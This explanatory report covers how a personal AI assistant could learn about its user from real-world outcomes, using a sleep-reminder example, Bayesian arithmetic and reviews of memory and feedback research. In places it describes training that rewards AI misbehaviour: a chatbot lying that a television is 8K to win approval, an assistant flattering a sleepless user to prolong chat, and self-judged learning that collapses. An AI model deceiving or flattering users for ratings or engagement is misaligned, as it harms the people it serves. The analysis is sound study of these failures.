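# How a personal AI assistant can learn about its user from real-world outcomes

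## What does it mean for an assistant to learn about its user from outcomes?

A personal AI assistant is a program that helps one person with everyday matters over months or years. It answers questions, keeps a calendar, sends reminders and sometimes acts on the person's behalf. Most assistants now run on a large language model, a program that can hold a conversation because it has learned from a large body of text how to continue a passage. To help a particular person, the assistant also needs a *user model*, which is whatever it stores or infers about that person and uses to predict what will help them. A user model can hold a stated fact (the user starts work at eight), a preference (the user hates phone calls) or a guess about how the user responds to things.

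An assistant usually builds its user model from conversations with the user, as the memory features of current products do. It can also learn from *outcomes*, which are what happened in the user's life after the assistant's advice or action, such as sleeping better or finding a job. The assistant compares what it expected with what happened and corrects its user model.

Suppose Maya sleeps badly and asks her assistant for help. The assistant proposes a reminder at 10:30 each evening to put her phone away and get ready for bed. Maya agrees and lets the assistant read the sleep record from her watch. After a week, does the assistant have any reason to think the reminders help her?

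By then the assistant has plenty of evidence, but most of it isn't about sleep. Maya tapped on the reminder on five evenings out of seven and opened the app more often than before. These are *engagement signals*, measures of use such as clicks, replies, session length or return visits. Recommendation systems rely on them. For instance, the system in *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) predicts from a user's history which likes and comments the next item will draw.

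On the third evening Maya also wrote "thanks, good idea", which is an *approval signal*, the user's immediate judgement of a response. Approval is closer to what matters than a tap is, but it can be hard to interpret. In *Learning through Discernment* (2026), where a small language model learns from users' reactions, the scoring instructions don't count thanks for the effort, sarcasm, hedging, silence or moving on without comment as a clear verdict. Maya's message is also weak evidence because on the third evening she knows hardly more than the assistant about whether the reminders improve her sleep.

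The watch record is better evidence, and because it comes from a sensor rather than the assistant's own judgement, it makes Maya's sleep a *verified outcome*. But she asked to sleep *better*, and the watch measures hours. She might sleep longer and wake up just as tired, so hours slept are a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that the assistant uses in place of what matters.

The same distinction applies to research on sleep apps. In *Reminders make people adhere better to a self-help sleep intervention*, Horsch, Spruit and colleagues (2016) gave 45 people an app with a sleep diary and a relaxation exercise. Each person had periods with self-timed reminders, automatic reminders and no reminders. People used the diary and the exercise more with either kind of reminder. The experiment was designed to measure use, and insomnia severity was only one of the exploratory measures. The finding is useful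 for designing reminders, but it doesn't answer Maya's question.

A reaction can also have several causes that call for different help. *ComBodied Agents* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) begins with an older adult who misses a dose of medicine. Software can send another reminder, but it cannot tell from the missed dose alone whether the person forgot, was confused, had side effects or had decided against the medicine. An assistant has to infer the reason because it cannot observe it directly. The paper proposes that an assistant keep a memory linking each reminder or recommendation to what followed, including acceptance, rejection, benefit and harm, and does not treat engagement as a measure of success.

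A little notation keeps these things apart.

| Symbol | Meaning | In Maya's case |
|---|---|---|
| x | context: what the assistant knows about the situation when it advises | a weekday evening, an early meeting tomorrow |
| a | the advice or action | a reminder at half past ten, or none |
| s | the immediate signal, of engagement or approval | a tap, a "thanks" |
| y | the outcome | hours slept, from the watch |
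| d | the delay before y arrives | until the next morning |
| θ | an unknown feature of the user | 1 if reminders help her, 0 if they do not |

The delay d is short here only because the assistant has settled for measuring hours of sleep. If Maya's real concern is her health in ten years, d is ten years.

One reason to make θ a fact about Maya rather than about people in general is that the same message can affect people differently. Takeuchi, Ishizawa and colleagues (2024), in *Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention for Stabilizing Sleep Hours of Japanese Workers*, messaged workers on about half the days, chosen at random, to compare their last night's sleep with their own average. Among workers with unstable sleep, a message on the first day lengthened the following sleep by an estimated 59 minutes. Among steadier sleepers, it shortened sleep by an estimated one minute. The average effect across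 all workers, 40 minutes, is a poor estimate for either group.

### One week of Maya's sleep

Bayes' rule is the standard account of how evidence should change a belief, where a belief is a probability that the assistant attaches to a claim. In words: take how probable each possibility was beforehand (the *prior*), multiply it by how probable that possibility makes the evidence (the *likelihood*), and rescale so that the results add up to one. The result is the *posterior*. In symbols:

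P(θ | x, a, y) = P(y | x, a, θ) × P(θ) / P(y | x, a)

The bar means "given". The denominator is the sum of the numerator over all values of θ, and dividing by it rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. P(θ) already reflects whatever the assistant knew when it chose its advice. Each round's posterior becomes the next round's prior, so evidence can accumulate night by night. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies the same rule to what a user says and does, while learning from outcomes applies it to y.

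Maya's assistant needs a prior, and for a new user the natural source is data from other people. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) starts from patterns in a whole population and then updates on the individual's answers. In the first stage of the Japanese study, 67 of 140 workers, or about half, fell into the unstable group, where messages later had a clear effect. Those were noon messages to office workers and Maya's are evening reminders, so the assistant can use P(θ = 1) = 0.5 only as a rough starting point.

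The likelihood needs three more numbers.

- **Maya's usual sleep.** Months of watch data put it at 6 hours 30 minutes a night.
- **The size of the effect, if there is one.** Say 30 minutes. Takeuchi and colleagues' 40-minute effect shrank by about 4 minutes a day, which averages out at 28 minutes over the first week.
- **The scatter from night to night.** Say a standard deviation of one hour, on a bell curve. Goparaju, de Palma and Bianchi (2025), in *Naturalistic sleep tracking in a longitudinal cohort*, used that figure in their simulations and report that it resembles what they saw in Apple Watch users.

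If reminders do nothing, Maya's sleep varies around 6 hours 30 minutes a night, and if they help, around 7 hours. On her seven nights with reminders, she slept for 6:10, 7:40, 5:50, 7:20, 8:00, 6:25 and 7:00. The average is 6:55, 25 minutes more than her usual sleep.

An average over seven nights scatters less than a single night does, by 60/√7, or about 23 minutes. The week's average lies 25 minutes from what "no effect" predicts and 5 minutes from what "helps" predicts. On a bell curve, the second possibility makes the week more probable than the first by a factor of

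exp[(25² − 5²) / (2 × 60²/7)] = exp(0.583) ≈ 1.79

With even odds beforehand, the posterior is 1.79 / (1.79 + 1), or about 0.64.

Maya would probably tell her friends about a week with twenty-five extra minutes a night, but it should only move the assistant from 50% to 64%. A more sceptical assistant that began at 20% would only reach 31%. Moving from 50% to 91% would take four weeks in a row with the same average.

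A single night is worse evidence than the whole week. The eight-hour night alone would have raised the belief from 50% to 65%, further than the whole week did, and the first night alone would have lowered it to 43%. Goparaju and colleagues show something similar with a simulated population of mostly seven-hour sleepers. One six-hour night is more likely to come from a seven-hour sleeper having a short night than from a true six-hour sleeper, and averaging over seven nights reduces the risk of confusing the two.

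The calculation treats nights as independent. *From night-to-night and from person-to-person* (Klau, Lancee and colleagues, 2026) gives some support for that: in eight weeks of diaries from 61 people with insomnia, the correlation between one night's sleep efficiency (the share of time in bed spent asleep) and the next night's was only 0.04. But these people's sleep also varied more than the calculation assumes, by an hour and a quarter from night to night. With that figure, Maya's week gets the assistant to 59% rather than 64%. Goparaju and colleagues also found that consecutive nights give a less accurate estimate of a person's average than nights picked at random, so even 64% is probably a little too high. And θ need not be all or nothing, since reminders might lengthen Maya's sleep by ten minutes, or make her anxious about bedtime and shorten it by ten.

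The most worrying assumption is that Maya would have kept sleeping 6 hours 30 minutes without the reminders. Perhaps she slept longer because a deadline at work passed that week. In the Japanese study, Takeuchi and colleagues compared days with and without a message and found that the messages lengthened sleep early in the trial. Yet average sleep over the whole trial was shorter than in the weeks of observation before it. An assistant that compared only before and after could have concluded that the messages reduced sleep.

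### What an outcome can change

If the assistant accepts the 64%, the watch data can change three different things: what the assistant believes about Maya, what it advises her, or the language model it runs on.

An assistant can change its beliefs about a user by simply adding a line to a file. Few assistants would do the arithmetic above, and a language model that simply has the history in its prompt does not reliably do the equivalent. *BED-LLM* (2025) reports that this approach often yields beliefs that are inconsistent with the earlier answers. An assistant could score the possibilities with the model's own probabilities, but *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* notes that typos and text length can shift them. *HabitusMem* (2026) uses written beliefs instead of numerical posteriors. A separate language model reads the history, writes beliefs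 about the user, each with its evidence, scope and status, and passes the relevant ones to an agent whose own parameters stay fixed. For Maya, the record might read "evening reminders may help; one week of watch data; tentative."

The assistant's belief about θ does not by itself determine its advice. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) separates an assistant's beliefs about a user from the policy that turns those beliefs into a choice. The textbook policy picks the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average of its value to the user under each possible θ, weighted by the probability of that θ. For Maya, a reminder is worth 30 minutes of sleep if θ = 1 and nothing if θ = 0. Its expected value was 15 minutes before the week and is about 19 after it. If a nightly reminder bothers her as much as losing 10 minutes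 of sleep, the assistant should send reminders both before and after the week. If it bothers her as much as losing 17 minutes, the assistant should send them only after seeing the week's evidence.

The advice can also change while the belief stays the same. Maya may decide that late evenings with friends are worth more to her than the extra half hour. *Human-Oriented World Model* (Hou, Mou and colleagues, 2026), a conceptual framework without experiments, points out that a new goal changes the grounds for the current decision without making an earlier statement of preference false. The framework leaves the choice of support to a policy outside the model of the person. It also calls for recording the proposal, the person's response, the action taken and the later outcome separately. If Maya accepted the reminder but stayed up anyway, her long sleep that night is poor evidence that reminders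 help.

Changing the language model itself requires training. In *reinforcement learning*, one kind of training, the program acts and receives a number (the reward), and the training procedure adjusts the program's parameters to make actions that earn more reward more likely. No one specifies the right action, so whoever defines the reward determines what the program learns to do.

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) is a common way to turn a raw language model into a helpful assistant. People compare answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those picks. They then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

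RLHF, then, rewards something like s, and the judgement usually comes from hired raters rather than the person who will live with the advice. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) instead learns directly from users' conversations, drawing on their long-term history and unprompted comments, although its experiments used a fixed dataset rather than a deployed model that keeps updating. This method still learns from what people say to the assistant, as does much of the wider field. The survey *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which outcomes refine the agent's picture of the user, but it formally defines the reward as feedback that reflects the user's satisfaction or alignment. Maya's hours of sleep would count towards such a reward only if somebody included them, and including them would create incentives of its own.

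How far a mistake spreads depends on which of these things the assistant changes. If it wrongly concludes from one lucky week that reminders help Maya, the error is stored in her user model, where she can find and delete it. If developers train a shared model on thousands of such weeks, the error becomes part of the parameters used for everyone and can't be removed by deleting an entry. One week can justify a tentative note about Maya, and perhaps another week of reminders. Similarly, Hou and colleagues let a single encounter refine only the current estimate, and require evidence from a range of situations to establish a recurring pattern.

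The assistant has to overcome four difficulties to turn data from Maya's watch into a user model she can trust. First, it has to choose a measure, and more hours of sleep may not be what she meant by sleeping better. Second, it has to observe the outcome, which it cannot do on nights when the watch is charging. Third, it has to wait for the outcome while still giving advice, and for many things people want help with, the wait is months or years. Fourth, it has to work out what caused the outcome, because Maya may have slept longer that week for reasons unrelated to a reminder at half past ten.

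## What do personal assistants learn from now?

A memory feature that works from conversations can record that Maya wants to sleep better, that she agreed to a reminder at 10:30 and that she thanked the assistant for it, but not how she slept unless she mentions it. Even if she writes "slept terribly again" the next morning and the assistant stores the complaint, to learn from it the assistant would still have to connect the bad night to the reminder and change its estimate of whether reminders help her.

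Researchers have built systems that learn from what happens after the assistant acts. Most use the user's reactions to the assistant, such as a correction, a follow-up message or a dismissed suggestion. A few record whether a task succeeded and use the result to rate the stored memories that the assistant used.

### Corrections and follow-up messages

Users often say so when an assistant gets something wrong. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent called PAHF that keeps written notes about each user and collects feedback at two points. Before acting, it searches its notes and asks a question if they don't resolve an ambiguity in the request ("Which drink do you prefer?"). After it acts, the user can correct it ("Actually, I like Sprite most now").

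The update works the same way for both. A language model first checks whether the reply contains anything about the user worth keeping, so a bare "thank you" changes nothing. It condenses the useful part into a short note and looks for the most similar note already in memory. If the two are similar enough, the model rewrites the old note. Otherwise, it adds the new one.

The two kinds of feedback fix different mistakes. A question helps when the agent knows that it doesn't know. It is no use when the agent is confident and wrong, because then it doesn't ask. Liang and colleagues turn this into a bound. Suppose a user makes T requests, a fraction γ of them are ambiguous, and the user's preferences change K times. If the agent asks k questions about each ambiguous request, and each question splits the remaining possibilities evenly into m groups, the expected number of mistakes grows no faster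 than

K + γT / mᵏ

Suppose a user makes 1,000 requests, 200 of them ambiguous, and changes preference three times. If the agent asks two questions with four options each about every ambiguous request, it makes 3 + 200/16, or about 16, mistakes, ignoring constant factors. Without corrections after the fact, the agent can keep making the same mistake after every change, and the number of mistakes grows in proportion to the number of requests, T.

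In the tests, language models played 40 users who asked a household robot to fetch and place things, and 20 users who shopped online. The agent learned each user's preferences, took a test without feedback, then met the same users with changed preferences and took another test. In the shopping tasks after the change, the agent chose correctly 70.3% of the time with both kinds of feedback, 66.9% with corrections only, 56.0% with questions only, and 27.0% with no memory. In the household tasks, the agent that could only ask questions fell to 35.7% after the change, below the 44.8% of an agent with no memory, because its old notes had stopped it from asking.

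PAHF would quickly learn that Maya doesn't want reminders on Fridays. But the bound assumes that a correction reveals the right action. This holds for drinks, because Maya knows which one she wanted, but not for sleep, because she doesn't know whether a reminder at 10:00 would have given her more sleep than the one at 10:30.

PAHF's users were simulated, but real people correct assistants too. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* measures how often they do so in WildChat, a collection of more than a million conversations between members of the public and ChatGPT. A language model sorted the users' messages, and in 26.5% of them the user tried a request again and said something about what was wrong or missing. Only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction, so a system that learned only from praise would have very little to learn from.

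The method, RLHI (Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction), turns these messages into training data in two ways. If a user has complained about an answer, a language model rewrites it to address the complaint, and RLHI pairs the rewrite with the original, marking the rewrite as better. If there is no complaint, the model writes 64 answers to the request, and a reward model scores them using a summary of the user's past conversations. RLHI then pairs the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. Training raises the probability of the better answer in each pair relative to the worse one, given the conversation and the summary. Unlike PAHF, which changes notes about one person, RLHI changes the parameters of a shared model.

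For held-out conversations from 100 users, a language model read each user's history and compared new answers with the ones ChatGPT had originally given. It preferred the new answers 32.5% of the time when they came from the untrained model, and 54.9% of the time when they came from a model trained on rewrites with a summary of the user in its prompt. Ten recruited people chose the trained models' answers over the untrained model's 73% to 74% of the time.

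The users' messages are real, but the researchers replaced the assistant's side of each conversation with answers from a Llama model to avoid training on ChatGPT's text. A complaint can therefore follow an answer that the user never saw. The mathematics experiment used simulated users, who pointed out which step of a solution was wrong. The raw feedback was also of mixed quality. Training on the rewrites improved the user-based score by only 2.5 points without a filter, compared with 23.4 with one. The filter relies on reward models, so their scores determine which complaints affect training.

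### Dismissals, thanks and other reactions

An assistant that offers help without being asked can also learn from whether the user accepts the offer. Shao, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Personalization*, built Coco, a desktop assistant that watches the screen and decides at each moment whether to offer help. Coco counts a decision to offer help as right if the user engages with the offer and wrong if the user rejects it.

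With only these two signals, Coco could avoid rejection by never offering anything. So the model also searches the record for missed chances, when Coco stayed silent and the user then got stuck, repeated the same operation or asked an AI for help. For each wrong decision, the model writes the output it should have produced. These corrected examples either train a small set of added parameters or lead to new rules in Coco's instructions.

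The measure is F1, a score between 0 and 1 that falls with both unwanted offers and missed ones:

F1 = 2 × accepted offers / (2 × accepted offers + rejected offers + missed chances)

Shao and colleagues first tested Coco on recorded computer sessions, with a language model playing four users who differed in how much help they wanted. Learning from examples of these users' reactions raised average F1 from between 0.12 and 0.19 to between 0.35 and 0.48 across three base models. This helped more than giving the model the simulated user's true persona, which produced an F1 of only 0.27 to 0.39. Coco also interrupted more after learning, and its false-alarm rate rose from about 5% to 25% with the model and method later given to real users.

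Ten people then used Coco for a week in their everyday work. Average F1 rose from 0.199 to 0.515. Six of the ten found none of its suggestions helpful on the first day, but all six found some helpful later. This is the best evidence here of an assistant adapting to real people as they use it. However, the trial was small and short, and Shao and colleagues describe no comparison group whose assistant stayed the same.

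Coco's F1 score can also rise without Coco getting any better. In the user study, a missed chance meant that the user asked for help while Coco was silent. Suppose that on one day a user accepts four offers, rejects five and asks for help three times while Coco is silent. F1 is 8/16, or 0.5. If the user stops asking and nothing else changes, F1 rises to 8/13, or 0.62. Even without this problem, a score of 1.0 would only mean that Coco offered help when people wanted it. The study didn't measure whether their work went better.

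Spoken reactions are harder to use than clicks because people are polite. *Learning through Discernment* tests how a model's learning over weeks depends on how its work is judged. A small language model does 30 simulated tasks a day and trains each night on the attempts judged good. When WebShop, a simulated online shop, judged the attempts by their true results, the model's exam score rose from 13 to about 62 out of 100 in a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own work, its score reached 55 by day 7 but fell to 27 by day 14.

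The alternative judge is a separate model that is given only the request and the user's reaction and stays fixed during the run, so the assistant can't influence how it is judged. An early version decided in a single step whether a reaction was good, bad or unclear. It classified "thank you so much for trying" as success, and three of five runs collapsed after the first night of training. The next version first checks whether the reaction is a clear verdict on the result, and scores it only if it is. On recorded reactions, it misclassified 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints as successes, down from 15.8%.

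Four of the five runs with this stricter reader scored 53 to 60 after two weeks, close to the 63 of the runs judged by true results. By day 60, their scores had fallen to between 9 and 22. Few of their lessons were wrong, but there were only about two a day, and the cause of the decline is not yet known. The skill the model learned, completing a purchase, was also narrow. It completed a purchase in 19% of exam tasks before training and in 99% after two weeks of being judged by true results, but the products it bought matched the request no better than before.

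The most useful result for Maya's case comes from a second benchmark, in which the assistant works in customer service and the customer sees the conversation but not the company's database. One customer asked the assistant to cancel all upcoming flights and thanked it warmly, although it hadn't completed the task. The reader correctly took the thanks as a clear verdict. But the assistant had succeeded in only 20% of the conversations that the reader accepted. Reading customers' reactions more accurately can't solve this, because the customers didn't know the task had failed. Maya's thanks on the third evening are unreliable for the same reason.

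Every user in these experiments was simulated. A real customer might check the booking later and complain, which would supply the missing evidence.

### Crediting a result to one stored memory

Suppose the assistant does find out how things went. It may have used several stored notes when it gave its advice, and it has to decide which of them deserve the credit. Simsek (2026), in *When to Forget*, proposes a very cheap answer called Memory Worth. Each memory carries two counters. Whenever the assistant retrieves the memory and the task succeeds, the first counter goes up. When the task fails, the second one does. The score is the share of successes:

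MW(m) = successes with m / (successes with m + failures with m)

If the assistant retrieves several memories at once, each gets a fraction of the count, and the fractions add up to one. A memory the assistant has never retrieved starts at 0.5. Keeping two counters rather than one ratio lets the assistant distinguish 8 successes in 10 from 80 in 100. Both give 0.8, but 80 in 100 is much better evidence.

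In an invented example, Maya's assistant counts a night as a success if her watch records at least seven hours of sleep. The assistant has two notes and uses one at a time. It retrieves "suggest a book instead of the phone" before a day off and "suggest packing the work bag by nine" before an early meeting.

| Note | Successes | Failures | Memory Worth | Success rate on the same kind of night without the note |
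|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest a book | 18 | 2 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Pack the bag by nine | 7 | 13 | 0.35 | 0.20 |

The note about the book scores 0.90 and does nothing. Maya sleeps well before a day off anyway. The note about the bag raises her chance of a good night from 20% to 35% and ends up with the lower score. In his experiments, Simsek classes a memory as low-value if it has at least ten retrievals and scores below 0.4, so the note that helps Maya would become a candidate for removal. The assistant can't see the mistake, because it has no figures for the last column. It always used the note on that kind of night. (The general problem of causes that the advice and the result have in common comes up later in the report.)

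Would more nights help? Simsek proves that the score converges, with probability one, to the memory's true success rate, which is the probability that a task succeeds given that the assistant retrieved the memory. The theorem lists six assumptions:

1. The joint pattern of retrieval and success doesn't change over time.
2. Whatever has happened so far, the assistant has at least some fixed chance of retrieving the memory in each episode.
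3. Given the history so far, whether the assistant retrieves the memory is independent of whether the task succeeds.
4. Each outcome is either a success or a failure.
5. Whenever the assistant retrieves the memory, the memory gets at least some minimum weight.
6. Given the history so far, the chance of success when the assistant retrieves the memory is always the same.

The independence of retrieval and success is an odd assumption. Taken literally, it means that a task is just as likely to succeed with a memory as without it, so every memory would converge to the same score and the assistant would learn nothing. The proof doesn't need this assumption, because it relies on regular retrieval, the minimum weight and the constant success rate. Simsek seems to mean that the assistant doesn't retrieve some memories mainly on hard tasks, and he names this as the assumption that most needs checking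 in practice.

If Maya's days off and early meetings fall at random, the proof's assumptions can hold for both of her notes. With more nights, the scores would then settle at 0.90 and 0.35. Both would be correct success rates, but the ranking would still be wrong. Simsek says clearly that the score measures association, not cause. He argues that it is still useful because memories that tend to accompany success are reasonable to retrieve. That is plausible when tasks are alike, but much less so when each memory has its own kind of task.

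His simulations support this. When 100 memories of known usefulness were retrieved at random, their ranking by Memory Worth had a correlation of 0.89 with the true ranking after 10,000 episodes. When the most useful specialist memories were retrieved only on hard tasks, the correlation was −0.33, which is worse than ignoring the scores. Counting only hard tasks raised it to just 0.14.

Memories that always appear together cause a different error. Simsek paired a very useful memory (0.90 on his scale) with a nearly useless one (0.05), and both ended up with a score of about 0.49. Their scores began to separate only when the assistant used the useful one alone in about 30% of episodes, a figure specific to this simulation. In a test with real sentences and a standard text-search model, a useful programming tip and a useless memory on a similar subject also received the same score, 0.77. That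 test did correctly lower the score of a fact that went out of date, from 0.97 to 0.17. But the tasks were scripted, and a keyword match decided whether the assistant had succeeded.

A personal assistant would also struggle to collect enough episodes. Even with random retrieval, the correlation was 0.66 after 2,000 episodes. Maya's sleep provides one episode a day, so collecting 2,000 would take five and a half years.

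### Stating the expectation first

Memory Worth scores a task as a whole, so if an assistant takes thirty steps and the last one fails, the memories behind the first twenty-nine are marked down too. *AdMem* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) scores each action separately. Before the agent acts, it must write down what it expects the action to achieve. Once the relevant observations arrive, a second language model, the critic, marks the action 1 if the result met the expectation and moved the task forward, and 0 otherwise. The critic also writes a short reflection, which becomes a new memory.

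Before sending the reminder, Maya's assistant might write, "she will be asleep by 11:15." Committing in advance is an improvement, because an assistant that explains a result afterwards can make almost anything look like success. But the assistant still chooses the expectation, and it can choose one that nearly always comes true, such as "the reminder will arrive at 10:30."

The mark then updates the memories that the agent used. Each memory i has a utility vᵢ between 0 and 1, and sᵢ measures how closely its original situation resembles the present one. AdMem models the chance of success as

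P(success) = 1 − (1 − p₀) × (1 − v₁s₁) × (1 − v₂s₂) × …

where p₀ is the chance that the action would have succeeded without any of the memories. In words, the action fails only if everything that could have made it succeed fails. Take p₀ = 0 and two memories, one with v = 0.8 and s = 0.5, the other with v = 0.5 and s = 0.4. The chance of success is 1 − 0.6 × 0.8, or 0.52. After a failure, both utilities go down. After a success, the memory that was more likely to have helped gets more of the credit.

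The formula can account for easy tasks, because p₀ is the chance that a task would have succeeded anyway. But Wang and colleagues set p₀ to zero in their experiments, which credits every success to the retrieved memories. Maya's note about the book would then again earn a high utility from nights when she would have slept well regardless. Using a single p₀ for all nights wouldn't fix this either, because her chance of a good night without advice is 90% before a day off and 20% before an early meeting.

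AdMem solved 441 of 707 benchmark tasks. The same language model solved 388 with no memory between tasks, and only 312 with an older kind of memory that stores routines from past successes. Most of AdMem's gain came from two of the eight groups of tasks, planning puzzles and simulated household chores, where lessons from one task carry over to the next. Each configuration was run once, and the experiments didn't test the stated expectations separately, so it is hard to know how much those expectations contributed. On 20 text adventures, AdMem's long-term memory without its planning and context management solved 4 tasks on the first pass, compared with 8 with no memory.

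*Personalized Memory Rubrics* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses an earlier step, deciding what to write into memory. Its model reads a long history of conversations in pieces and revises a summary of the user after each piece. At the end it answers a question from the summary, and all the revisions share a single reward of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not.

To divide up the credit, a language model compares successful and failed attempts and writes a rubric, a list of things to check in a good summary. Part of the rubric applies to all users and part to one user, since overwriting an old preference is right for somebody who often changes their mind and wrong for somebody who mentioned a passing exception. A frozen copy of the model then reads the summary along with the rubric. In attempts that ended in a correct answer, the words that the rubric makes more likely get extra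 credit in training. In failed attempts the rubric has no influence, because Han and colleagues consider it better at finding what helped than what went wrong. The final answer still determines whether an attempt counts as good or bad, and the rubric can only change the size of the credit. Han and colleagues report gains over other memory systems on four benchmarks.

A correct answer can be checked, but it isn't an event in the user's life. The model could answer "When does Maya want to be in bed?" perfectly while she lies awake until two. AdMem's results come from benchmark tasks, such as buying a product in a simulated shop, with a language model judging each step. Memory Worth's are simulated successes and failures. The two counters could also record real outcomes, such as whether Maya slept seven hours, provided that somebody had decided this was the right thing to count and Maya was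 wearing her watch.

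## How does pleasing or engaging the user differ from improving the user's results?

At 11:15 one night, Maya is in bed with her phone and writes to her assistant, "Can't sleep again. It's not the scrolling, is it? I've only been on for half an hour." The assistant could reply in one of two ways.

The first agrees with her, says that half an hour is nothing and everybody needs to unwind, and asks if she would like to talk about what's on her mind. The second tells her that it might be the scrolling, and suggests that she put the phone away now and look at the week's sleep figures in the morning.

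Suppose the assistant could send each reply on many such nights and average what followed. The numbers here are invented.

| Objective | Agree and keep talking | Suggest putting the phone away |
|---|---|---|
| Use: further messages that night | 12 | 1 |
| Approval: chance of a thumbs-up | 80% | 55% |
| Later benefit: sleep that night | 6 h 05 min | 6 h 35 min |

The assistant should send the first reply if its objective is use or approval, and the second if its objective is Maya's sleep. Better predictions wouldn't remove the conflict, because even an assistant that knew all six numbers exactly would have to choose which row to maximise.

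Use and approval can also conflict. If Maya asks for an alarm at seven and the assistant asks four questions before setting it, her use goes up but she approves of it less. If it just sets the alarm, she is pleased and the conversation ends sooner.

### Why people use things more than they want to

People can use a product heavily without benefiting from it. Companies often treat use as evidence of benefit anyway, because people who keep choosing a product presumably want it. Economists call this reasoning *revealed preference*. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host might refill the bowl, thinking the guest loves crisps, while the guest is hoping somebody will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right. The host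 can't tell these cases apart by watching how much the guest eats.

Kleinberg and colleagues turn this into a model of a user going through a stream of items, such as posts or videos. The user's impulsive side, system 1, reacts to the current item, while a forward-looking side, system 2, weighs the platform against other ways to spend the time. They treat system 2's preferences as what the user actually wants. They also assume that the platform is trying to make the user happy rather than to earn money, so any harm comes from misreading the user's behaviour.

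Four quantities matter:

- **v** is the average value of an item to system 2 while it still wants to read.
- **W** is the value of spending the same time on something else.
- **q** is the chance, after each item, that system 2 wants another. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it.
- **p** is the chance that an item appeals to system 1. When one does, the user moves on to the next item automatically, even if system 2 has had enough.

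On average, then, the user wants 1/(1 − q) items. After that, the user keeps reading until an item fails to appeal to system 1, which adds p/(1 − p) unwanted items on average. This gives

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

Each unwanted item makes the session longer and the user worse off. In one example, v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.8, and the platform makes its items more and more tempting.

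| p | Average session length | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 items | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 6 items | 1.5 |
| 0.7 | 7.3 items | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, a session would last eight items and leave the user worse off by 0.5. System 2 can foresee this and decides whether to visit at all, so the user quits. Until then, a platform measuring session length would have seen only improvement. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that the people who publicly delete their accounts are often the heaviest users.

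Longer sessions can also mean that the user benefits more. Starting from the second row, raising q from 0.8 to about 0.84 keeps the items worth reading for longer. The average session grows from 6 items to 7.3, as it did when p rose to 0.7, but the benefit rises to 2.2 instead of falling to 0.2. The platform can't tell from session length which of the two changes it has made.

When Maya's assistant asks her at 11:15 at night what's on her mind, the question raises p when W is high, because her alternative to chatting is sleep. The same question on a Sunday afternoon might do her good. An assistant that learned from conversation length would treat both occasions the same.

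Use can also rise because a product has become worse at its job. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment on the Bing search engine in which a bug gave users very poor search results. Queries per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user rose by more than 30%. People had to search again to find what they wanted, and they clicked on more advertisements because the advertisements looked more relevant than the search results.

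Management's long-term goals were to raise Bing's share of all queries and its revenue per search, so by those goals the bug looked like a great success. The experiment compared randomly chosen groups of users, which is the best way to find out what a change causes, and it correctly showed that the bug raised queries and revenue. It would have been a mistake to read the increase as a benefit to users.

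Kohavi and colleagues then broke the monthly number of queries into parts:

queries per month = users × sessions per user × queries per session

They recommend raising sessions per user, because satisfied people come back. Queries per session should fall, provided that people still find what they came for. A fall alone is ambiguous, because people also stop searching when they give up. Likewise, if Maya sends fewer messages per task, she may have finished sooner or given up.

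### Rating advice before and after the result

People usually rate a chatbot's advice at the end of the conversation, before they know how the advice turned out. Their approval is therefore a limited guide to results, although it looks safer than use because the user at least judges the advice. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares what happens when a chatbot learns from these early ratings with what happens when the ratings come later.

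They start from the user's utility, which depends on what the user does after the conversation and what the world turns out to be like. Let w be a possible state of the world and U(w) the utility the user can expect in that state. A rating at the end of the conversation reflects the *foresight value*, which uses the user's own beliefs at that moment:

foresight value = sum over w of b(w) × U(w)

Here b(w) is the probability that the user gives to w after talking to the chatbot. The *hindsight value* replaces the user's beliefs with the predictions P(w) of a separate model of the world, which the developer can keep from seeing the conversation:

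hindsight value = sum over w of P(w) × U(w)

Suppose a customer needs an 8K television, but the one on offer isn't 8K. Buying a suitable television is worth 1, buying an unsuitable one is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. If the chatbot tells the truth, the customer buys nothing. If it claims that the television is 8K and the customer is 90% sure that this is true, the foresight value of buying, meaning the value the customer expects at the time, is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Training on foresight therefore rewards the lie. The hindsight value is −1, because the television is unsuitable, so training on hindsight rewards the truth.

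A chatbot can raise the foresight value by giving better advice or by making the customer more optimistic, but optimism alone doesn't raise the hindsight value. Liang and colleagues argue that this protection holds even when the separate model is inaccurate, because the chatbot can't change that model's predictions by persuasion. An inaccurate model can still cause poor advice to be rewarded.

They tested the idea in a simulated shop. Each customer wants a product with a particular feature and can choose between three products, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot sees the whole table of features and the customer doesn't, so the customer has to ask. Some entries in the table are missing, which gives the chatbot the option of admitting that it doesn't know. The measure of true utility is simple:

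- 0 if the customer buys nothing.
- −1 if the customer buys a product without the required feature.
- Otherwise, the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the customer paid.

A customer who pays $1,000 for a suitable television when another suitable one costs $800 gets a utility of 0.8.

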